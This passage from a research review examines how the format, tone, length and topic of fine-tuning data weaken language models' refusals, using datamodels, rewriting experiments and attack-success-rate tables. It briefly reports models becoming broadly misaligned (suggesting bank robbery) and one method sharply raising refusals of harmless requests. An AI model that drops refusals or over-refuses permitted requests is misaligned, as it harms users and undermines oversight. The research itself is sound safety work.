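The researchers trained those 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photos, at about 17 seconds per network. Each test photo got its own datamodel, and all the datamodels were fitted using the same networks. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was above 0.99, with each actual outcome averaged over 100 networks trained on the same half. The datamodels also predicted the effect of removing specific groups of 10 to 1,280 photos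 (correlation 0.96), although they had been fitted only on random halves. The researchers say they have little theoretical justification for why a linear equation works so well.

Doing the same for a language model would take far too long. If one fine-tuning run and its safety test took ten minutes, 300,000 of them would take a single processor almost six years.

### The linear datamodeling score

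Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this kind of prediction into a general test for attribution methods, including influence functions. They draw new random subsets *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ of the training data, train a model on each and compare the actual outcomes with the predicted ones. If *τᵢ* is the score that a method gives example *i*, the linear datamodeling score is

LDS = ρ( {*yⱼ*}, {Σ_{*i* in *Sⱼ*} *τᵢ*} )

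where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over the subsets. A method gets a high score only if its numbers predict what happens when the data change, which is a much stricter test than whether the top-ranked examples look relevant. It takes about 100 to 500 trained models.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so a method can score 1 even if all its predictions are a hundred times too large. Random variation between runs limits the score. Suppose the data make ASR vary between subsets with a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Even perfect predictions of each subset's average ASR would correlate with single runs at about 5/√(5² + 8.6²) = 0.50. Unless researchers average several runs on each subset, a low LDS for ASR could mean either a bad method or a noisy outcome.

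### What random inclusion separates

In an ordinary dataset, examples that weaken refusals may come along with others that also weaken them. Random inclusion breaks this link. Whether a run contains one example tells us almost nothing about which others it contains, so a simple comparison gives the causal effect of example *i* under this training procedure:

effect of *i* = average *y* of runs with *i* − average *y* of runs without *i*

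An example's weight still reflects the combined effect of all its features, so averaging the weights of all the lists in a dataset would be confounded in the same way as averaging their influence scores.

Random halves are also a poor way to study a feature because they hardly change how common it is. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are lists, a random half contains 500 lists on average, with a standard deviation of only 15. The share of lists therefore stays within about half a percentage point of 10% in nearly every run, which is too little variation for a regression to show much about the effect of lists.

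### Blocks of crossed features

Datamodels are better suited to studying dataset features when researchers include or exclude whole blocks of examples. Suppose researchers sort examples by length (long or short), tone (formal or casual) and topic (maths or general). These features give eight blocks of equal size, such as long casual maths answers. For each training run, they toss a coin for each block to decide whether to include it, so the regression estimates eight weights instead of thousands.

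Suppose it produces these weights, in percentage points of ASR:

| Block | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|
| Long, formal | 1 | 5 |
| Long, casual | 3 | 11 |
| Short, formal | 1 | 1 |
| Short, casual | 3 | 3 |

The *main effect* of length is the average weight of the four long blocks minus that of the four short ones, or 5 − 2 = 3 points. Tone and topic can't explain this difference, because both groups have the same mix of tones and topics. An *interaction* is how much one feature's effect depends on another. Long answers add 6 points to the weight of general data (8 − 2) and nothing to that of maths data (2 − 2), so the interaction between length and topic is 6 points. A researcher who looked only at the main effect would wrongly expect shortening maths answers to help.

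Features that the design doesn't cross can still be confounders. If long answers are more often lists than short answers are, the main effect of length will include any effect of list formatting. Adding format as a fourth feature would double the number of blocks to 16, and some combinations are rare. For example, a dataset may contain very few short, casual maths answers. The scarcest block limits the size of all the others.

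The amount of training also complicates the datamodel weights, because each extra block either adds updates or, if the number of updates is fixed, leaves fewer passes over the other blocks. Comparisons between blocks are less affected, because adding any block changes the amount of training in the same way, so the change largely cancels out.

### What the design costs

If each block appears in half of *N* runs, the number of runs needed to detect a block effect of *δ* is about

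*N* = 4 (1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With *σ* = 8.6 points, the run-to-run figure for random Alpaca subsets in the experiments of He and colleagues, and *δ* = 5, this gives 93 runs. The same runs provide estimates for all eight blocks. Comparing each block separately with one shared control group would take nine groups of 47 runs, or 423.

| Difference of 5 points in | Runs needed |
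|---|---|
| Main effect of a feature | 47 |
| Effect of one block | 93 |
| Interaction between two features | 186 |
| Interaction between two blocks | 371 |

The main effect requires the smallest sample because it averages over all eight weights. The last row is for testing whether two blocks do more or less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. These figures are for one planned test. A standard correction for testing all eight blocks raises 93 to about 151.

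The number of runs needed depends heavily on *σ*. Detecting a block effect of 5 points would take 31 runs if *σ* were 5, and 784 if it were 25. Some training procedures are much more stable. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. At 2.5 points, the formula gives only eight runs, which is fewer than the nine numbers the regression has to estimate.

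### Cheaper approximations

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, replaces most of the retraining with a calculation. It treats a trained network's output as a linear function of its weights, which lets it represent each training example by its gradient. It then compresses the gradients with a random projection and applies a standard formula for how a simpler model, logistic regression, changes when one example is left out. Averaging over a handful of trained models reduces noise. On an image task and a language task, TRAK predicted outcomes about as well as datamodels did and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

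This kind of prediction has done much worse on instruction data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on three instruction collections, including Dolly, and tried to predict its loss on exam questions after dropping a random 1% of the examples. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The test was hard because it fixed the data order and starting weights, so the methods had to predict what would have happened to that particular model. A method that correctly predicts the average over many seeds can still fail this test if the average effect of dropping 1% is tiny.

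MAGIC, their own method, scored 0.97. It gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and calculates exactly how the outcome *f* would respond to a small change in each weight. To do so, it works backwards through the whole training run, from the last update to the first, and adds up the contribution of each example at each step. The prediction for a new set of weights *v* is

*f̂*(*v*) = *f*(1) + Σᵢ (∂*f*/∂*vᵢ*) (*vᵢ* − 1)

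This is an influence function that needs neither an approximate Hessian nor the assumption that training has reached a minimum. One calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. It covers one outcome, which can be an average over many requests, such as how much more probable a set of refusals is than a set of compliant answers. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the method to many outcomes at once, which would help researchers who want a separate prediction for every request.

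MAGIC still needs a differentiable stand-in for refusal. It also needs a smooth training procedure, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard procedures are not smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred updates of earlier training fix this, and fine-tuning starts from a model that has had far more. MAGIC's predictions also get worse as more data is removed, which is a more serious problem for studying dataset features. They were clearly less accurate with 20% of the data removed than with 1%, and the crossed design removes about half in every run. MAGIC may therefore be better for choosing which examples to examine than for estimating the effects of whole blocks.

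### Regressions on data mixtures

Developers who choose pretraining data already use a method similar to the block design, but their regression uses each source's share of the data instead of whether the source is present. *RegMix* (2024) trains small models on random mixtures, fits a regression from the shares to the outcome, uses the regression to search for the best mixture, and trains a large model on that mixture. *Olmix* (2026) compared several kinds of equation and found that a log-linear one fitted best. It also found that the number of runs needed depends on both the equation and the number of sources.

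The sources' shares of the training data have to add up to 1, so raising one always lowers another. The coefficients therefore only describe what happens when some sources replace others. If more maths reduces the attack success rate (ASR), that could be because maths protects refusals or because it replaces data that damages them.

The method also relies on data mixtures ranking in the same order for small models as for large ones. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) found that this roughly holds for the loss on a single kind of text, but larger test models help a great deal when the goal combines varied measures. Assuming that it holds for refusals seems risky, because in the experiments of Hawkins and colleagues, the same Hindi data raised harmful compliance in one small model and lowered it in another.

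### Refusals as the outcome

No published study appears to have fitted a datamodel to refusals or ASR. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method, but measures safety with toxicity and truthfulness tests. Paulo and colleagues retrained on many subsets of bad advice, but they chose the subsets by score and didn't fit a regression on which examples each subset contained.

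Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's crossed experiment does use ASR, and it gives a good idea of the problems a linear datamodel would have. They fine-tuned two models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, mixing 500 safety examples into each stage. They switched two training signals on and off. "Exposure" trains the model on the safe answers in those examples, and "distillation" trains it to match the original model's output scores on them. The table shows the average ASR over three task orders.

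| Model | Neither | Exposure | Distillation | Both | Both, if effects added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.6% | 1.0% | 46.7% | 7.1% | −21.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.4% | −32.2% |

Adding the separate effects predicts a negative ASR, which is impossible. The researchers report interactions of 29.0 points for Mistral and 33.6 for Llama, which are the gaps between the last two columns. Most of each gap is unavoidable because a rate can't fall below zero. Even if the ASR with both signals had been zero, the interactions would have been 21.9 and 32.2 points.

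One remedy is to fit the equation to the log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit. Adding effects on that scale predicts an ASR of 0.4% for Mistral with both signals, compared with the actual 7.1%. The interaction looks real for Mistral, since adding distillation to exposure made it comply more often. For Llama, the predicted ASR is 0.1% and the actual ASR was 1.4%, or about three requests out of 240, which a few judging errors could explain. Ilyas and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting how strongly a network favoured the right label instead of whether it was right, which also keeps more information. The equivalent for refusals would be the difference in log probability between refusing and complying, but that measure would again be a stand-in for actual behaviour, with the same weakness.

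A regression on ASR alone would also make exposure look like the best choice for Mistral, even though exposure raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 13.0% in the original model to 66.4%. Researchers can fit a second regression to those refusals with little extra compute, because it uses the same trained models.

The order of training also matters, and inclusion indicators don't record it. When the training data contained no safety examples, the science questions raised Llama's ASR by 4.6 points if they came first and by 12.9 or 21.7 points if they came last. Order matters less when all the data is shuffled together.

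### Thresholds and redundant data

The bad-advice experiments of Paulo and colleagues show how a datamodel could miss a large effect. Training on 1% of the data caused little misalignment, but training on 5% caused as much as training on the full dataset. Random halves of the dataset would all be far above this threshold and give nearly the same rate of misalignment, so most of the datamodel's weights would be close to zero. The regression would therefore predict that removing all the bad advice has almost no effect.

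The small amount of training probably explains part of this threshold. One pass through 1% of 5,900 examples in batches of 16 takes only four updates, and the learning rate rose over the first ten. When the researchers repeated the most influential 1% to match the full number of updates, training on it produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% still produced very little.

Redundant blocks cause the same difficulty. Suppose any one of the eight blocks is enough to raise ASR from 5% to 40%, and further blocks add nothing. A block then makes a difference only in runs that contain none of the other seven. If a coin toss decides whether each block is included, that happens once in 128 runs, so the block's estimated effect is 35/128 = 0.27 points. Detecting this effect would take about 31,000 runs. If each block instead appears in a quarter of the runs, the other seven are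 all absent 13% of the time and the effect rises to 4.7 points.

Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with images. They argue that small subsets are better for finding effects that many examples share, and large subsets for finding effects that depend on a few, so they estimated datamodels at several subset sizes. For fine-tuning data, it would make sense to include some runs with only one or two blocks.

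### Beyond the sampled mixtures

A fitted equation may also fail for mixtures unlike the ones in the experiment. *GR-SAP* (2026) varied the amount of safety data mixed into fine-tuning on GSM8K. When the mixing ratio rose from 0 to 0.1, OLMo 2's share of harmful answers on one test fell from 2.94% to 1.67%. A straight line through those two points would give −0.9% at a ratio of 0.3. In most cases, harmfulness rose again at higher ratios, and for Llama 3 on the same test it rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

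In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues found that the source of the safety data matters as well. A few examples from the Aegis collection cut ASR sharply, though adding more sometimes raised it again. Safety got worse as the share of examples from another collection, BeaverTails, grew. A single coefficient for "safety data" would hide both patterns. Adding a squared term for each share would let the datamodel fit a curve, but only runs at high ratios can show where the curve bends. Researchers who use a datamodel to choose a new mixture therefore need to train on that mixture before they rely on the prediction.

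## Experiments that change the form, length or tone of responses

A datamodel can estimate only the effects of examples already in the dataset. If every list in the dataset gives practical advice, retraining on subsets won't separate the effect of the list format from the effect of the advice. Researchers can instead edit the data, keeping the instructions and rewriting the answers to change one feature while preserving as much of the content as they can. They then fine-tune one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, and compare the two ASRs. This holds the topic fixed, but rewriting an answer nearly always changes more than one feature.

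### Numbers added to Alpaca answers

In 2024, He and colleagues used this design after noticing that their scores ranked many lists as risky. They reformatted the answers of 100 random Alpaca examples as lists and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on them. They also trained on 100 examples whose instructions already asked for a list, which they found by searching for phrases such as "Give a list of".

| 100 Alpaca examples | ASR | Standard deviation, five runs |
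|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 points |
| The same examples, rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 points |
| Answers to requests for lists | 39.4% | 7.0 points |

Rewriting the answers as lists raised the ASR by 42.5 points, or about nine standard errors, so chance can't explain the increase. This is much stronger evidence that the form of the answers matters than a high share of lists in a ranking. But the artificial lists did more damage than the real ones, by 16 points or about four standard errors, which would be odd if the list format were the whole cause.

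The published examples of the edits suggest why they didn't. In one, the researchers put "1." in front of an essay about voting and kept the wording of its opening. In another, they inserted numbers into the middle of a sentence about the United Nations, which then read "These members include 1., Afghanistan, 2. Albania". Neither answer is much like an ordinary list. Most of the real lists that He and colleagues print have no numbers, including one that is a string of adjectives separated by commas.

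So the edit made the answers look more like lists, but it also changed the first token of some and made others less fluent. The first token may matter a great deal, because a reply that starts with "1." can't start with "I'm sorry". He and colleagues also suggest this explanation. The clumsy text could itself weaken safety, since it is harder for the model to predict and training on it may change the weights more.

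Numbering the essays also changed how well the answers matched the instructions. Real lists follow instructions that ask for lists, so the model can learn to write them on request. But a model trained on numbered essays may learn to start with a number whatever the request is, and that habit would carry over more easily to harmful requests.

A simple control would put another unexpected opening, such as "Answer:", in front of the same 100 essays and sentences. If the ASR rose about as much, lists would explain little of the increase.

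The test requests could also have favoured lists. He and colleagues tested their models on AdvBench, which includes requests that call for a list, such as "Give step-by-step instructions for how to steal someone's identity". A model trained to write lists might give most of its harmful responses to requests like these.

### Lists, poems and requests in the same style

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested how the style of fine-tuning data affects safety. They took 1,000 Alpaca instructions unrelated to lists or poems and used GPT-4o to reduce each to its core, such as "Explain the role of analytics in marketing". They then added a style at the start ("Create a list to explain...") or at the end ("...by creating a list"), and did the same for poems. GPT-4o wrote a new answer to every version. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set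 three times and tested it on 2,134 harmful requests put into the same styles.

Training raised the attack success rate whatever the style, but most sharply when the harmful requests were in the style the model had trained on. The rise was already prominent soon after 0.4 of a pass through the data (about three updates). Whether the style came at the start or the end of the instruction made little difference. Replacing half of the styled examples with plain ones reduced the effect.

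Models trained on lists still had the largest overall increase in ASR, including on requests in other styles, while those trained on the original, varied instructions had the smallest. This helps to explain why Hsiung and colleagues' uniform cluster of list-style examples did so much damage. The poem instructions were just as uniform but did less damage overall, so uniformity is probably not the whole explanation.

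In a larger experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples in each of six styles. The table shows how much the ASR changed on harmful requests in the same style as the training data.

| Style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 points | +28.0 points | +7.5 points |
| Poem | +29.1 points | +39.4 points | +28.2 points |
| News story | +39.7 points | +34.2 points | +1.6 points |
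| Legal document | +70.5 points | +56.7 points | +43.7 points |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 points | +13.2 points | +16.0 points |
| Code | +11.4 points | +36.0 points | +2.9 points |

Legal documents had the largest effect in every model, and lists were never among the top two. These figures cover only matching requests, not spillover to other styles, so they are consistent with the smaller experiment. The starting points also differ. Qwen already answered at least half of the harmful requests for Shakespearean English before fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase.

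The model seems to associate compliance with the kind of answer requested rather than particular words. After training on "Create a list to...", it also complied more often with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The effect was much smaller for requests that shared only the word "Create".

Xiao and colleagues found similar evidence when they mixed 50 refusals of harmful requests into the 10,000 poem examples. Llama's ASR on harmful poem requests still rose by 16.6 points when the refused requests were in their original, varied styles, but fell by 1.5 points when the refused requests asked for poems. For lists, however, both sets of refusals worked equally well.

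These experiments don't isolate the form of the answer, because the instructions changed along with it. The content changed too, since GPT-4o wrote every answer from scratch and a poem about marketing analytics contains different information from a list about it. But using GPT-4o for every answer rules out differences between human and machine text. A fuller design would vary the instruction and the form of the answer independently, so that some requests for a list are paired with a paragraph and vice versa.

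### Markdown answers that preserved refusals

In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that lists made models safer. They had noticed that fine-tuning on CRAFTSG, a set of questions and answers about Singapore, did little harm to safety. GPT-4 had written the dataset's answers as neat lists in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and bullet points, and the researchers suspected that this structure was protective.

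To test the idea, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the answers in three other datasets and gave it three CRAFTSG answers to show the format. The datasets covered medicine, Python programming and science, with about 18,000 to 26,000 examples each. They then trained three chat models with LoRA on the original and the rewritten versions. The table shows the ASR on 5,000 direct harmful requests after training on the original answers (left of each arrow) and the rewritten ones (right).

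| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Medicine | 15.3% → 4.5% | 41.2% → 37.7% | 11.1% → 6.3% |
| Python | 4.3% → 2.7% | 29.8% → 21.3% | 3.2% → 5.7% |
| Science | 3.7% → 1.5% | 46.7% → 12.2% | 5.6% → 5.3% |

Rewriting lowered the ASR in eight of these nine comparisons, and in all nine on a second set of 5,000 requests that included jailbreak attacks. Some of the differences are small, and the researchers report only one figure for each combination, but nearly all the differences are in the same direction.

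The rewritten medical answers may have done less harm because they were more predictable to the model, rather than because of their format. Llama replaced encyclopedia-like text with text typical of a chat model. Llama-3-8B's training loss was 1.23 on the original answers and 0.55 on the rewritten ones, so the average probability it gave to each correct token rose from about 29% to 58%. The rewriting procedure contributed to this by keeping five candidate texts at a time and favouring the more probable ones. More predictable answers usually give smaller gradients, so training on them may change the model less. Fraser and colleagues likewise found that training on a model's own answers did much less harm than training on the originals.

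Li, Chen and colleagues also think familiarity matters, but they attribute it to the format. They argue that chat models learn from similar data and so share a tendency to write Markdown lists. To separate the effect of format from that of wording, they would need a version in which the same Llama model rewrote the medical answers as ordinary paragraphs. If that version were equally safe, the lists would make no difference to safety.

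The researchers also tried the reverse edit, turning the CRAFTSG answers into plain prose. The ASR of Llama-3-8B on direct requests fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if Markdown had protected the models. They then found that about 15% of the answers contained phrases such as "as an AI language model". Removing these phrases from the plain version had a large effect.

| CRAFTSG answers | With AI statements | Without AI statements |
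|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 4.1% | not tested |
| Plain prose | 3.1% | 39.3% |

Mistral's ASR rose by 14 points after the same removal, while Qwen2's rose by only 1.4. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the statements preserve a model's safety training by reminding it of its identity. A simpler explanation is that the statements were partly refusals. Many included an apology or said that the model couldn't answer, usually because the question concerned recent events. Removing them would then be much like removing thousands of safety examples.

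Markdown answers without the AI statements are the most important untested combination for judging the effect of answer structure. An ASR also near 39% would mean that the format offered no protection, while an ASR of about 4% would mean that it offered a great deal and that the AI statements hid this effect in the first comparison.

The two list experiments may contradict each other less than they seem to, because their edits were so different. The CRAFTSG answers used as models have a sentence or two of introduction before the first item, whereas He and colleagues' edit could make the number the first token. The training also differed: one experiment used 100 examples and full fine-tuning, and the other used many thousands of examples and LoRA. A fluent list with an introduction could do no harm while a stray "1." at the start of an essay does a lot. Training on fluent lists with and without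 the introductory sentence would test this.

### Warmer and colder answers

Tone is somewhat easier than format to change without altering the content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations with 3,667 responses and had GPT-4o make each response warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

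The warm models' error rates on tests of medical and general knowledge were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. But the warm models refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the original models did.

The training data may have helped to preserve those refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six types of conversation, one of which was refusals, partly to avoid training the models to stop refusing. Roughly 270 of the conversations therefore showed a model declining a request, so the result applies only to warm data that includes refusals. AdvBench is also a fairly easy test, as the results of Lyu and colleagues suggest.

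Ibrahim and colleagues also rewrote the same responses in a colder style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on the rewrites. Cold training mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. However, their main comparison of refusals covers only the warm and original models, so it doesn't show whether a colder tone affects refusals.

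In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) followed the same warming method on 3,231 examples from the same source, but the jailbreak rate rose in two of their four models. In a third, Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was already 94.3% before training, so it had little room to rise.

This doesn't show that the warm tone caused the increase, because they didn't test a model trained on the original, unwarmed conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data might have raised the rate just as much. The lack of this control also weakens another of their findings. They rewrote the users' messages to be blunter and more sceptical, left the assistant's answers unchanged, and found that the resulting models were safer than the warm ones. They credit the blunter users, but the absence of warm answers could also explain the improvement.

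The safest models in this experiment were trained on data that paired blunt users with warm, "de-escalating" answers. Both of the study's measures of harm fell in all four models, which is useful for developers who want a friendly assistant. The experiment is hard to interpret as a test of tone, because rewriting the answers this way also changed what the assistant was willing to do. De-escalation means calming a hostile user without endorsing a harmful premise, and Cheung and Yang chose it partly because it gives examples of warmth combined with refusals or limits.

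A clearer test of register would fine-tune models on the original, warm and cold versions of the same conversations, with refusals removed from all three, and test them on harder requests than those in AdvBench.

### Length

None of these experiments changes length alone, although length probably changed in all of them except He and colleagues' small edits. Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to separating out its effect. Their warm models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models. When they adjusted statistically for this difference, the effect of warmth on errors fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. But they adjusted for the length of the models' replies and measured accuracy, so the result provides little evidence about whether short or long training answers weaken refusals.

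The effect of length is hard to isolate even by rewriting responses. An editor might cut a 180-word answer to 120 words without losing anything important, but cutting it to 15 words would remove most of the content. Lengthening an answer adds either filler or new information. An experiment that keeps the content fixed can therefore test only modest changes in length, and their effects may be too small to detect without many runs.

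Answer length also changes how much each token counts in training. If the loss is averaged over each answer's tokens, the first five tokens make up a third of the average for a 15-token answer but only 3% for a 150-token one, so shortening answers makes the model learn more from how they begin. Researchers could keep the opening sentence identical in the short and long versions and weight its tokens so that they contribute the same share of the loss in both. If the difference in attack success rate then disappeared, the opening's weight would be a better explanation than length itself.

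The long version also contains more text, so an effect is convincing only if it appears both when the two versions have equal numbers of examples and when they have equal numbers of tokens.

### Controls for rewriting

The most useful control is a placebo, in which the same model paraphrases each answer without changing the feature being tested. For a test of lists, the placebo would be new paragraphs with the same content. Researchers can compare it with the originals to measure the effect of rewriting itself, including changes in fluency and familiarity. To test the effect of the list format, they can then compare the lists with the placebo instead of the originals.

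A fuller test of the list format might use five versions of the same examples:

| Version of the answers | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | Shows the damage from the data as it stands |
| Paraphrased paragraphs | Measures the effect of rewriting |
| Lists after an introductory sentence | Tests the list format |
| Lists without the introduction | Tests the opening tokens |
| Lists turned back into paragraphs | Checks for lasting side effects |

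If results vary as much between random subsets as He and colleagues found, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 13 runs per version, or 65 in all, which is manageable for sets of 100 examples. Training on several versions of the same subset should also reduce the noise, because differences between subsets would partly cancel out.

Researchers can also check the effect of form by rewriting text in both directions. If turning paragraphs into lists raises the ASR, turning lists into paragraphs should lower it. A rewriting model that always makes text blander would move the ASR the same way in both cases, so the two estimates would disagree. Li, Chen and colleagues rewrote text in both directions, but their two results are hard to compare because they used different datasets, one of which contained the AI statements.

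Before training, researchers should also check whether the rewriting has changed other features of the answers. Length, toxicity, reading level, the first few tokens and the model's loss are all quick to measure. The loss figures that Li, Chen and colleagues published make familiarity a plausible alternative explanation for their results. If another feature has changed, researchers can revise the rewriting instructions, or at least avoid attributing the whole effect to the format.

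Researchers also need to read the rewritten text. Li, Chen and colleagues found that 1% to 3% of their rewrites had failed, often because the model had copied material about Singapore from its instructions into answers on other subjects. Some science answers were only a number or a letter, so there was nothing to format. Repairing these failures changed most of the attack success rates by less than a point.

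Small samples can miss such problems. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 rewritten messages. Even if all 50 were faithful, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, which would be more than 200 of their 3,667 responses. Cheung and Yang checked 100 examples and judged that 95% preserved the content. At that rate, about 150 of their 3,069 examples would have changed meaning, and even 100 can be enough to damage a model's safety.

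If rewriting an example fails, researchers should remove that example from every version of the data, including the original. Cheung and Yang lost some examples when they rewrote the users' messages, because the output was malformed or the wrong length, leaving 162 fewer than in the warm set. If the lost examples were unusually long or difficult, the versions differed in the kinds of questions they contained.

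Finally, researchers should use several rewriting models. Xiao and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Cheung and Yang all used GPT-4o, while Li, Chen and colleagues used one Llama model. Every model has characteristic wording, which may appear in every list or warm reply it writes. If an effect persists with a different rewriting model, it is much less likely to come from that wording.

### Rewriting twice

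*RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) offers a more systematic correction for side effects. It measures how much a feature such as length or sentiment changes the score from a reward model, which rates answers to guide the training of chat models. Simply rewriting an answer to change the feature and comparing the two scores can mix the effect of the feature with that of clean-up, because the rewriting model may also remove typos and odd phrasing from the original.

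Their solution is to rewrite the rewritten answer back again. Let *W* = 1 stand for a list and *W* = 0 for a paragraph, and write *x*→0 for answer *x* rewritten as a paragraph. If *x* starts as a list, the estimated effect of the list format on a score *R* is

*R*(*x*→0→1) − *R*(*x*→0)

If *x* starts as a paragraph, it is

*R*(*x*→1) − *R*(*x*→1→0)

The rewriting model has now rewritten both texts in each comparison, so its side effects should largely cancel out. The overall effect is the average of the two estimates, weighted by the shares of lists and paragraphs in the data.

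The same idea works for fine-tuning if *R* is the ASR after training on a whole dataset. Suppose that using lists instead of paragraphs raises the ASR by 6 points, from 20% to 26%, and that rewriting the text lowers it by 4 points because the text becomes more familiar.

| Starting format | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
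| Paragraphs | 20% | 22% (lists) | 16% (paragraphs) | 22 − 20 = 2 points | 22 − 16 = 6 points |
| Lists | 26% | 16% (paragraphs) | 22% (lists) | 26 − 16 = 10 points | 22 − 16 = 6 points |

A single rewrite gives an effect of 2 or 10 points depending on the starting format, while the double rewrite gives the correct 6 points in each case. In their own experiments, Reber and colleagues found significant differences between single and double rewrites for length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness.

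The correction assumes that the second rewrite has no further side effects. If it made the text even more familiar and lowered the ASR by another point, the estimates in the table would be 7 and 5 points instead of 6. The error would be much smaller than with single rewrites, and it would be visible because the two estimates would be off in opposite directions and so disagree. The text must also fully return to its earlier format. A paragraph that still runs "First... Second... Third..." keeps part of the list's structure, so comparing it with a list would understate the effect.

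Fine-tuning experiments also take more compute than Reber and colleagues' setting. A reward model can score a new text in moments, but each new version of a fine-tuning dataset needs its own set of training runs. A placebo needs as many runs as a double rewrite and also puts both sides of the comparison through the rewriting model, so it may be the simpler choice for a first experiment. The double rewrite is better when changing the format causes side effects that ordinary paraphrasing does not, such as losing the explanations that linked one point to the next.

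## Experiments that change topic, harmfulness, novelty or stated intent

The topic of an answer is harder to change than its format. A paragraph can become a list and keep most of its content, but an answer about fractions can't become one about gardening unless the question changes too. Researchers who study content therefore rely on matched datasets, which share as much as possible, often including the questions, and differ in the content of the answers or the user's reason for wanting them.

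The experiments measure two outcomes, lost refusals and emergent misalignment. Lost refusals show up in replies to harmful requests, but emergent misalignment also appears in answers to harmless questions. For example, the model suggests robbing a bank when someone asks how to make money quickly. A feature of the data could cause one without the other, so it matters which one a study tested.

### Maths questions and worked reasoning

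He and colleagues noticed many maths questions among the Alpaca examples that their method ranked as risky. To test whether maths was the cause, they searched for instructions with words such as "Calculate" or "Convert" and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 of them. The ASR was 56.3%, compared with 41.0% for 100 random GSM8K examples and 13.0% for 100 random Alpaca examples. Both maths results are more than three standard errors above the random Alpaca result, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

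But a keyword search also selects for other features typical of a category, such as the short, direct answers to conversion questions. GSM8K's worked solutions likewise differ from ordinary Alpaca answers in more than topic. The damage varied widely within GSM8K, depending on which examples the researchers selected.

Later studies disagree even about the same model and dataset. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before LoRA training on GSM8K or MedQA, and at most 1.4% afterwards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of the same model, and of Gemma-2-2B. Both studies used the same maths problems, so the topic can't explain the disagreement. Differences in training settings and test requests seem more likely explanations.

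In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate maths from the reasoning that goes with it. They fine-tuned eight open models and measured how often each gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. They call the effect "reasoning-induced misalignment", but by the definitions above it is a loss of refusals.

In one experiment, researchers kept the maths questions but replaced the task of solving them with copying earlier information from the prompt. The rate of harmful answers fell by 0.05 percentage points on average, compared with a rise of 5.27 points after training on worked solutions. So exposure to the wording of maths questions is not enough to weaken refusals. The comparison doesn't prove that reasoning is responsible, though, because copied text is very easy to predict and training on it may hardly change the weights.

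In another experiment, they edited the reasoning itself. They had identified several "effort-minimizing" habits, such as seeking easy confirmation of a first answer instead of checking it. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite one set of long GSM8K solutions to include these habits and another to remove them. The table gives the average change over the eight models, calculated from the published results.

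| Fine-tuning data | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Direct calculations, no working | +0.9 points |
| MATH500, with working | +1.0 points |
| GSM8K, with working | +5.0 points |
| GSM8K, long solutions, habits removed | +1.8 points |
| GSM8K, long solutions, habits added | +14.9 points |

The last two rows are the best-matched pair because they use the same questions, their solutions are similar in length, and the same model edited both sets. Adding the habits did more damage than removing them in seven of the eight models. This is fairly good evidence that something in the reasoning other than its topic and length matters.

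It is less clear what that something is. Yan and colleagues found the habits partly by examining how models reason about harmful requests, so the edited solutions may teach a style that already accompanied harmful answers. The habits can't be the whole cause, because harmful answers from Mixtral-8x7B rose by 29 points even after it was trained on solutions without those habits.

Direct calculations did little harm on average, although the "Calculate" and "Convert" examples had done a lot of harm to Llama-2. If maths as a topic weakened refusals, we would expect more consistent results. The effect of maths data seems to depend on the kind of answer and on the model.

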